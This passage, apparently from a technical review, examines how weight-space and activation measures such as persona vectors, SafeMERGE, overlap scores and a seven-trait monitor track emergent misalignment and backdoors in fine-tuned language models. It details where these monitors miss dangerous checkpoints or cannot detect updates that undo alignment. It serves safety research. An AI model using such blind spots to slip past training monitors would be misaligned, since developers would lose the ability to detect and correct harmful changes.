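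Other monitoring methods use more than one number from the weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger activates. They trained a simple classifier on 20 statistics computed from each LoRA addition, and it correctly classified every unseen test case in three model families. The method required neither running the models nor knowing the triggers, but it did need known examples of backdoored additions for training. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduces an unsupervised method that analyzes weight differences without access to the fine-tuning data.

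### Direction without size

A cosine ignores the size of a weight change, so it can miss movement that a position score would show. With a contrastive vector w, the copy trained on the opposite trait sits at 0 and the copy trained on the trait sits at 1. The base model lies between them, exactly halfway if the two copies moved equally far in opposite directions along w. A new fine-tune with weight change τ shifts the position by the cosine between τ and w, multiplied by |τ| / |w|.

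Suppose w is 2 units long. A fine-tune with a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.5 moves the model 0.25 of the way along w, toward the trait. If developers then mix the same harmful data with a large amount of mathematics, the model might still move 0.25 of the way, but with a total change 10 units long, the cosine would be only 0.05. Developers who looked only at the cosine would miss the harmful part of the training. The cosine is better for judging what kind of change the training made, and the position is better for measuring how far the model moved toward the trait.

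Plain distance, which ignores direction, reveals even less about safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) merges a medical or financial model with a safety-trained one by adding both task vectors to their common base model. The merged model's distance from each original is therefore the length of the other original's task vector. The merged models were almost equally far from the two originals, which the paper suggests might explain their good balance of knowledge and safety, but this shows only that the two vectors had similar lengths. The paper itself warns that distances might not correlate with performance.

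### SafeMERGE

Comparing whole models can hide damage in individual layers, so *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares them layer by layer. The method is meant to repair models that become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. For each layer, it subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from those of its aligned version, usually the official chat model. The difference, V, represents what alignment training changed in that layer.

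They then take the layer's LoRA update, ΔW, and multiply it by VVᵀ, which emphasizes the parts of the update that act in the same output directions as V. The criterion is the cosine between the update before and after this step:

ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW)

Djuhera and colleagues treat a layer as unsafe if its ρ is below a threshold. They then blend the layer's update with one from a copy of the model trained on safe answers to harmful prompts. Thresholds between about 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, and the safe copy usually contributed 10% to 40% of the blend.

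They fine-tuned four chat models on grade-school math and measured the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts. The table also gives position scores on a scale where the original chat model is 0 and the fine-tuned model is 1.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original | Fine-tuned | After SafeMERGE | Position after SafeMERGE | Math accuracy, fine-tuned | Math accuracy after SafeMERGE |
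|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 0.11 | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | −0.15 | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | −1.41 | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | −0.52 | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Three models ended up safer than they were before the math training. This is possible because the blended layers come from a copy with additional safety training, not from the original model.

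Raising the threshold brings in more layers from the safe copy, which makes the model safer but worse at its task. Some of the safety improvement would therefore occur whichever layers the method selected. A comparison with Euclidean distance, which measures the size of a change, provides better evidence for the criterion. When Djuhera and colleagues used distance to select layers in Llama-3.1-8B, math accuracy fell to 42.1% and the model still gave unsafe answers 17.4% of the time. Large updates often contained useful math skills.

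The criterion has a blind spot, though. Djuhera and colleagues write that it catches updates that are perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but their formula cannot detect opposition. Written out, it is

ρ = |VᵀΔW|² / (|ΔW| |VVᵀΔW|)

The numerator is a square, so ρ is never negative, and reversing the sign of ΔW doesn't change ρ. A layer whose fine-tuning exactly undid its alignment training would get the same score as one whose fine-tuning repeated it. The criterion measures whether an update acts along the same directions as alignment training, regardless of whether it strengthens or weakens the effect of that training.

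### The Overlap Score

Some weights matter much more to safety than others, so two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimate the damage from a small weight change Δθ as

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each direction of weight space. Springer and colleagues estimated it from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominate, so a change along one of them does much more damage than an equal change elsewhere.

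The full matrix would be too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so they treated each weight matrix separately and used a random projection to compress its update to a vector u of 4,096 numbers. The Overlap Score is uᵀFu. Doubling an update quadruples the score, and reversing the update leaves it the same. A cosine with a contrastive vector instead changes sign when the update is reversed and is unaffected by the update's size.

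To test the score, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. A judge model rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
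| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

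With full fine-tuning, the financial and medical datasets had Overlap Scores similar to that of the openly harmful dataset, and the three benign datasets had much lower scores. The selected Alpaca instructions look harmless, but researchers had picked them by comparing gradients, the weight changes that training on each example would produce. They made both models about as harmful as bad medical advice did, yet their Overlap Score did not clearly stand out from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suspect that the cause is noise from the compression or the variety of the instructions.

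The math problems belong to the benign group with low overlap, but full fine-tuning on them raised the Qwen model's harm score from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 for bad medical advice. On that model, overlap separated the types of dataset better than it predicted harm.

With LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes an F computed before training less reliable. They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment without test prompts. However, computing it requires the finished weight change, so developers have to train the model first.

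Their theory gives another reason to distrust measurements made at the start of training. Under certain conditions, an update that begins at right angles to the sensitive directions gradually bends toward them. Movement along those directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Early in training, doubling the training time raises this minimum 16-fold. The sensitive directions can also shift. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning concentrated the sensitivity in one type of component in the model's later layers, so developers may need to measure F again during training.

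### How the training method affects weight measures

Weight measures can also give different results for LoRA and full fine-tuning because the two methods produce different behavior from the same data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used both methods to train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned models did so 0.3% of the time.

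Drake and Eberstadt then measured how much of each weight update lay along a misalignment direction taken from the model's activations. They divided the result by the amount expected for a random direction, so a score of 1 is chance level. The LoRA update for insecure code scored 3.68, and a control trained on secure code scored 1.71. With full fine-tuning, the scores were 1.43 and 1.45, respectively. The models with high scores were the same ones that became broadly misaligned.

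That agreement depended on which direction Drake and Eberstadt used. They had derived the first from misaligned and aligned answers to their own test questions. They expected the same pattern with a persona vector, an activation direction for a character trait, that they had built independently of those answers. The pattern did not appear, and every score was between 1.04 and 1.49. If they had started with the persona vector, they would have found no sign of misalignment in the weights.

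### When behavior changes but the weight position does not

Even a well-chosen direction may capture very little of the weight change that matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tried to repair three misaligned models by removing the part of their weight change that lay along a misalignment direction. That part made up only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment.

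Behavior can also return to normal while the weights barely move along the line. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose developers edited the weights to change their behavior and then fine-tuned them further. In some runs, much of the old behavior came back. Yet the models moved back by only 0.004 on average, and never by more than 0.02, on a scale where 0 is the edited strength of the weights along the steering direction and 1 is their original strength. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but almost none of that change reversed the edit. Developers who checked only whether the edit was still in the weights would have concluded that it was intact.

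## What can the position of a model's activations reveal?

Activations show how a model's weights process a particular text. A weight change that barely moves the model along a chosen line in weight space can still change its activations a lot. To turn activations into a position, researchers have to choose a direction to measure along and a set of prompts. Both choices affect the result, as does the training method.

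### Building an activation direction

Most methods compare activations from two situations that differ in one trait. The best-known example is the persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can build one from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language:

1. They write system prompts that tell the model to show the trait and others that tell it to suppress the trait.
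2. They run the model under both kinds of prompt and record its activations at one layer.
3. They average the activations for each kind and subtract one average from the other, d = h₊ − h₋.

To see whether fine-tuning changed the trait, they run the model from before the training and the model from after it on the same prompts. If h₀ and h₁ are the two models' average activations, the shift along d is

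s = (h₁ − h₀) · d / |d|

Suppose the two prompted states are 8 units apart and fine-tuning moves the model 2 units toward the trait. Dividing 2 by 8 gives a quarter of the distance between the anchors. The anchors here are one model under two prompts instead of two models. Many researchers skip the division and report only the shift, s. Their scale has a 0, the model before fine-tuning, but no 1, so they must determine separately how large a shift is dangerous.

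Persona vectors can predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts. Adding a persona vector to a model's activations brings out its trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The vectors also keep much of their meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, which had learned only from general text. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although the vectors kept changing for much of that early training.

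A direction can reflect more than the intended trait, because a model told to be reckless also writes about different things. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this by having the model write each answer under a neutral prompt. The model then reads that answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Since the answer is identical both times, the difference in activations must come from the description.

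The study built a small set of directions in this way for each of four topics, including code. The sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. But the overlap was higher, 0.801, for directions that captured writing style, so a direction that recurs across topics may have nothing to do with safety. About 82% of the shared persona structure did, however, lie outside the shared style structure.

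Opposite kinds of training don't necessarily move a model's activations in opposite directions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained toward a different trait, on 50 neutral prompts. No two shifts pointed in opposite directions, even for traits that were opposites in behavior. A direction common to all the shifts made up about 52% of the length of each, so two shifts with nothing else in common would still have a cosine of about 0.52², or 0.27.

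### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If every misaligned model moved the same way, one direction could serve as a scale for all of them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2025. They studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They found a direction by comparing its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that direction from a copy trained on reckless sports advice cut the copy's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also found a similarity of 0.90 between independently trained misaligned models, against a chance baseline of 0.11.

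But these models had all learned from bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement extends to other kinds of data. They extracted directions from two models with 32 billion weights, and rewrote some of the advice as code to separate its content from its format.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
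| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the aesthetic preferences as code lowered the cosine from 0.80 to slightly below zero, so much of the agreement between misaligned models may come from the format of their training data.

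Removing the wrong direction can also make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed its own misalignment direction, the rate fell to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction found in the insecure-code model, the medical-advice model's rate rose to 15.28%.

Cosines can also be high because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes unrelated vectors look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine among the six pairs was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice. For comparison, directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code had cosines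 of 0.75 to 0.84.

Misaligned models seem to have some parts in common. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to misalignment in three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model. Three of the top five heads were in the same places in every fine-tune. But a direction taken from one misaligned model is safe to use as a scale only for models trained on similar data.

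### Monitoring seven traits

To detect emergent misalignment during training, Nghiem and colleagues measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they combined 30 questions with each of five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it. This gave 150 sets of activations for each side. The trait's direction was the difference between the two sides' averages, scaled to length 1.

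They extracted these directions once, before fine-tuning. They then ran the 115 neutral prompts every ten training steps and computed the seven shifts. Activations are about 80 times as large in some models as in others, so they divided the shifts by the length of the original model's average activations.

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with LoRA on seven datasets, using 1,000 examples at a time and three random seeds. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, grade-school math, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. They used the other three only for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The test runs produced 468 checkpoints, or saved versions of the models.

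At each checkpoint, the model also answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o rated the answers. If all 72 answers were usable, at least five had to be misaligned for the checkpoint to cross the 6% danger threshold, so a single answer could change the label of a borderline checkpoint.

The axis that captured 78.6% of the variation in the calibration runs combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking. The seven directions overlap, which by itself makes one axis look dominant. If the shifts had kept their lengths but pointed in random directions, the main axis would still have captured as much as 54.5%. The observed 78.6% is clearly higher, but it is less striking given that baseline.

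The axis also reflects more than harm. In Llama and Gemma, almost every dataset, including the math problems, moved the model in nearly the same direction. Dangerous training usually moved it farther, but distance did not always separate more misaligned models from less misaligned ones. The two Llama runs described earlier both ended up at about 0.49 on the main axis, although their misalignment rates were 4.0% and 29.2%.

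Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each model's misalignment rate from all seven shifts. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. The table compares it with simpler monitors on the 468 test checkpoints, 217 of which were dangerous. AUROC is the same measure as the ROC AUC in EleutherAI's experiments, and a value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

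| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Position on the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Distance moved in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

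The seven-trait monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints, while the main axis missed 41. Llama, the model with the two runs at 0.49, accounted for 35 of those 41. The persona vector caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

Using seven traits instead of one explains only part of the monitor's success. Much of it came from the random forest's ability to fit a more complicated relationship than a linear formula can, since a linear formula amounts to measuring a position along one straight line. When the researchers replaced the random forest with a linear formula, the seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The main axis alone did almost as well with a linear formula, missing 19.4% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 21.1% of safe ones.

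A random forest missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints using honesty alone and 1.8% using honesty and corrigibility, the same as with all seven traits. The choice of traits mattered more than their number. Using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, it missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. Using seven directions unrelated to safety, such as formality and humor, it missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

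The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. The alarm came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the 6% threshold. The monitor is mainly useful for showing developers when to run a full behavioral test.

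### The harmless twin runs

A monitor could score well on these datasets by detecting fine-tuning in general, because the harmful runs also tended to change the models more. Nghiem and colleagues therefore took prompts from the reckless sports data and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each one. They trained each model on the reckless answers in one set of runs and on the safe answers in another, using the same prompts and training settings.

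| Model | Misaligned after reckless answers | Misaligned after safe answers | Predicted after reckless answers | Predicted after safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.5% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

Safe training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as reckless training did. On a scale where the original Llama is 0 and the recklessly trained one is 1, distance alone would put the safely trained model at 0.72, although it gave no misaligned answers. The seven-trait monitor's average predictions were on the correct side of 6% for all four models, including the safely trained one, though it underestimated the high rates of misaligned answers.

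It missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints in these runs and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, a range where a few answers determine whether a checkpoint is labeled dangerous.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

All of these monitors were trained on LoRA runs. When Nghiem and colleagues repeated the test runs with full fine-tuning, the dangerous runs ended up shifted in nearly the same direction as with LoRA (cosines of at least 0.91). But the shift leveled off within ten steps, while with LoRA it had built up over about 60.

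The LoRA monitor still ranked the fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but it missed 21.7% of the dangerous ones. A monitor that used only the main axis missed 34.8%. The predicted rates were too low, so lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the seven-trait monitor's misses to 8.9%. Finding that threshold required the misalignment rates of the fully fine-tuned models, which developers would not know in advance.

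In those experiments, the two methods at least moved the models in the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt found a case where the methods did not. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which made the LoRA models broadly misaligned but barely affected the fully fine-tuned ones. They also varied the LoRA rank, which limits how complex the weight change can be, and measured the cosine between each model's activation shift and a misalignment direction.

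| Training on insecure code | Cosine with the misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.1% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so training relies on a misaligned persona that the model already has. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without the persona. But in the smaller models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, higher ranks led to more misalignment, with average rates of 7% at rank 4, 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128.

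In a control, full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model against the misalignment direction almost as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did. The average cosines over four runs were −0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code, a difference well within the variation between runs. The movement therefore came from the training method and not from the harmful content, so the negative cosine does not mean that insecure code made the model safer.

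Even the sign of the cosine depends on the text used for the measurement. Drake and Eberstadt first measured the shifts on the answers from which they had derived the direction. When they switched to 200 unrelated answers, the LoRA versions of the chat model also had slightly negative cosines, from −0.03 to −0.08, while full fine-tuning still had the lowest, at −0.21. A developer who treated zero as the border between safe and unsafe would have judged the LoRA models differently on the two sets of answers.

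Activations can also move without a change in behavior. In one of five LoRA runs on insecure code, the chat model gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time, but its activations moved 6.6 units toward misalignment. The secure-code control gave misaligned answers at the same rate, and its activations moved 2.0 units.

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on the training data. Bad medical advice made the same chat model misaligned 25.1% of the time with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by pushing the activations away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning. This raised the average misalignment rate from 19.2% to 28.4%, whereas pushing along a random direction lowered it to 12.0%. They explain that training compensated for the push by moving the model further toward misalignment.

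Blocking the direction during LoRA training on insecure code had the opposite effect. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when the researchers blocked a random direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a larger effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Removing a set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. Developers who want to use a direction to control training, not just monitor it, therefore have to test the effect with their own data and method.

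### What recalibration requires

Developers have to recalibrate a monitor when the relationship between activation shifts and misalignment changes. They fine-tune the model in the new setting, measure its misalignment rate at many checkpoints, and refit the monitor. The behavioral tests used to measure misalignment take the most resources. After calibration, each checkpoint requires only one pass through the 115 prompts.

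Even rewording the prompts can make recalibration necessary. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 system prompts, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints that went undetected rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Choosing a new alarm threshold lowered that share to 4.6%.

A new model can be a bigger problem. The random-forest monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 14B, although it missed none for Phi-4, which also has 14 billion weights. Calibrating it on Qwen 14B's own training runs reduced the share it missed to 16.4%. Developers could not have known beforehand which of the two models the monitor would fail on.

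The calibration runs also need to include enough dangerous checkpoints. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues left out all the harmful-advice datasets and then tested the monitor on that kind of data. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the reckless sports data, it missed 68.0%, including all those from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Those three models had only three dangerous calibration checkpoints left between them, while Mistral still had 65 and its monitor missed 1.9%.

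A monitor for long training runs needs long harmless runs in its calibration data. Training on ordinary instruction data for 626 steps moved the models so far that a monitor using only the main axis flagged about 69% of the harmless checkpoints. A revised monitor was also calibrated on a long harmless run, and it took into account the step number and the average movement per step. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice and flagged no more than 2.8% of the harmless ones for any model.

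Recalibration did not fix the monitor's failure on models that were already misaligned when training began. The monitor measures shifts from the starting point, so such a model begins at zero like any other. The original monitor never raised an alarm in these runs. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint, safe or not, at thresholds up to 15%. It did best at a threshold of about 22%, where it missed 21% of the checkpoints above that rate and wrongly flagged 10% of those below it. Developers therefore need to test the starting model's behavior before they can interpret any shift away from it.

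## Does behavior change evenly on the way from one model to the other?

The amount of misbehavior halfway between the two reference models, at position 0.5, depends on how the models in between are constructed. Researchers mainly construct them by choosing at random between the two models' outputs, blending the models' probabilities, or averaging their weights. For a yes/no behavior, simple formulas describe random choice and blending. No such formula exists for averaging weights, which is what researchers do when they merge models, so they have to measure how behavior changes along the way.

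### Mixing two models' outputs

Suppose the first anchor misbehaves on a prompt with probability a and the second with probability b. To mix them by random choice, a program passes the prompt to the second model with probability q and otherwise to the first. The chance of misbehavior is then

x = (1 − q)a + qb

Rearranging gives q = (x − a) / (b − a), which is the ordinary position score. The misbehavior rate rises in a straight line as q goes from 0 to 1.

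Geometric blending multiplies probabilities instead. It raises the first model's probability for each possible output to the power 1 − q and the second model's to the power q, multiplies the two, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, the two possible outcomes have these values:

- misbehavior: a^(1 − q) × b^q
- no misbehavior: (1 − a)^(1 − q) × (1 − b)^q

Dividing the first value by the second cancels the rescaling and gives the odds of misbehavior:

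x / (1 − x) = [a / (1 − a)]^(1 − q) × [b / (1 − b)]^q

Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples. With L for the log-odds of each probability,

L(x) = (1 − q)L(a) + qL(b)

Here the log-odds change in a straight line, and the position is (L(x) − L(a)) / (L(b) − L(a)). Language models are easy to blend this way because they compute raw scores, called logits, before converting them to probabilities, and averaging two models' logits is the same as blending their probabilities geometrically. The formula is exact only for a single choice, such as whether an answer begins with "yes" or "no", while a long answer involves many such choices in sequence.

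The rate scale and the log-odds scale can give very different positions for the same model. For example, if the two anchors misbehave 0.1% and 40% of the time and the tested model does so 2% of the time, the model's position on the rate scale is 1.9 / 39.9, or 0.05. On the log-odds scale, the first anchor is at −6.91, the tested model at −3.89 and the second anchor at −0.41, so the model's position is 3.02 / 6.50, or 0.46.

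If every harmful answer does the same amount of harm, the rate scale is the natural choice. The log-odds scale shows early movement better, since a rise from 0.1% to 2% is a twentyfold increase. But it depends heavily on the exact rate of a very safe anchor. If that rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the tested model's log-odds position would rise from 0.46 to 0.60, while its rate position would stay at 0.05. A test with 500 prompts would be too small to distinguish those two anchors, because neither would be likely to give any harmful answers. The log-odds are also undefined if the measured rate is zero.

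The log-odds formula also applies to individual prompts, and a test result is an average over many prompts. The table shows what happens between the same two anchors in three cases. In the last column, the second anchor misbehaves 99.9% of the time on 40% of the prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 40%.

| Position along the path | Random choice | Blend, all prompts alike | Blend, misbehavior concentrated |
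|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 12% | 39% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If all prompts are equally likely to produce misbehavior, most of the increase comes near the second anchor. If the misbehavior is concentrated in certain prompts, almost all of the increase comes in the middle, because the log-odds on those prompts go from strongly negative to strongly positive. A steady change in the logits can therefore look like a sudden jump in behavior. Researchers need the rates for individual prompts to tell which case applies, because the anchors' overall rates of 0.1% and 40% are consistent with both.

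A blend can extend beyond the anchors, but random choice can't, because it uses q as a probability. At q = 2, the blend in the middle column would misbehave 99.8% of the time. Researchers can use this kind of exaggeration to find rare behavior.

### Averaging weights

A merged model's weights, θ_q, lie at position q on the straight line between the anchors' weights, θ_A and θ_B. If the anchors are so similar that the logits change almost linearly with the weights, averaging the weights has almost the same effect as averaging the logits, and the blended curves in the table are a reasonable first guess. If the anchors are further apart, the merged model could in principle be much worse than either anchor.

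Researchers check for this by measuring the loss along the line. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as the largest amount by which a merged model's loss exceeds the straight line between the anchors' losses:

barrier = maximum over q of { loss(θ_q) − [(1 − q) loss(θ_A) + q loss(θ_B)] }

Two models have linear mode connectivity if their losses are similar and the barrier is close to zero. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that no merged model's loss be noticeably higher than the worse anchor's. Suppose the anchors have losses of 2.0 and 3.0 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 2.9. The stricter definition gives a barrier of 0.4, because the anchors' average loss is 2.5, while the looser one gives no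 barrier, because 2.9 is below 3.0. Base models and their fine-tuned versions often have quite different losses on the same text, so it matters which definition a paper uses.

Models that share a training history are the most likely to be connected. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay in the same low-loss region, or basin. They conclude that such models are linearly mode connected, but their proof assumes that the basin is roughly convex, meaning that it contains the straight lines between its points. This assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so connectivity still has to be checked by experiment.

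In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merged the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which reasons at length first. The difference between the two models' weights was 7.9% as large as the Instruct model's weights, compared with only about 0.6% for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. Despite this larger difference, the merged models worked all along the line. When the researchers instead deleted a random half of the weight differences and doubled the rest, the model lost nearly all its ability to use language. On average, that operation leaves the position unchanged but moves the model off the line by about the full distance between the anchors. The region of working models around the line is evidently narrow in some directions.

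Models trained from different random starting points usually need to be aligned before their weights are averaged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's list of weights but not what it computes. Two networks can therefore do the same thing with very different weights, and averaging them mixes unrelated neurons. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's often still leaves a barrier between transformers, the kind of network behind language models. When Theus and colleagues also matched the attention heads and rotated the networks' internal coordinates, they found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models and between independently trained vision transformers.

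All of this concerns loss, an average over a large amount of text. A model organism may predict ordinary text about as well as its base model, and the loss can stay flat along the line between them while the rate of harmful answers jumps. A low loss barrier also doesn't show that the two models produce their answers by the same mechanisms.

### A condition for steadily rising accuracy

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which accuracy has to rise all the way from a weaker model to a stronger one. They write the merged model's chance of answering a question correctly as a straight line plus a deviation:

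p_q = (1 − q)p_A + qp_B + δ_q

They assume that the stronger model, B, is at least as likely as A to answer each question correctly, and that the deviation δ changes by at most M per unit of q. The slope of the average accuracy is then at least G − M, where G is the gap between the two models' average accuracies, so accuracy cannot fall if M is smaller than G. With a gap of 10 points, for instance, the straight line gains 1 point over each tenth of the path, so accuracy keeps rising as long as the deviation lowers accuracy by less than 1 point over each tenth.

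Researchers can't know M in advance. To measure it, they have to test the merged models, and those tests would already show whether accuracy rises. The condition is therefore more useful for describing what can go wrong than for predicting it. Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five sets of math problems, include an example. In the table, Instruct is at position 0 and Thinking is at position 1.

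| Position in weights | Accuracy | Position by accuracy | Answer length in tokens | Position by length | Answers with explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 78.4% | 0 | 4,489 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0.27 | 4,937 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 0.70 | 5,858 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 1.17 | 8,684 | 0.56 | 100% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 88.2% | 1 | 11,967 | 1 | 100% |

Accuracy peaks before the end of the path and then falls by 1.7 points. At q = 0.7 it is 4.6 points above the straight line, and this difference shrinks to zero by q = 1. The condition fails on that stretch because the difference shrinks by about 15 points per unit of q, well above the 9.8-point gap between the two models.

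The model halfway along in weights is at 0.70 by accuracy but only 0.18 by length. Explicit reasoning, which the researchers detected by its opening marker, goes from absent to universal between 0.3 and 0.7. The activations at that marker change gradually, and their position along their main direction of variation has a correlation of 0.974 with the position in weights.

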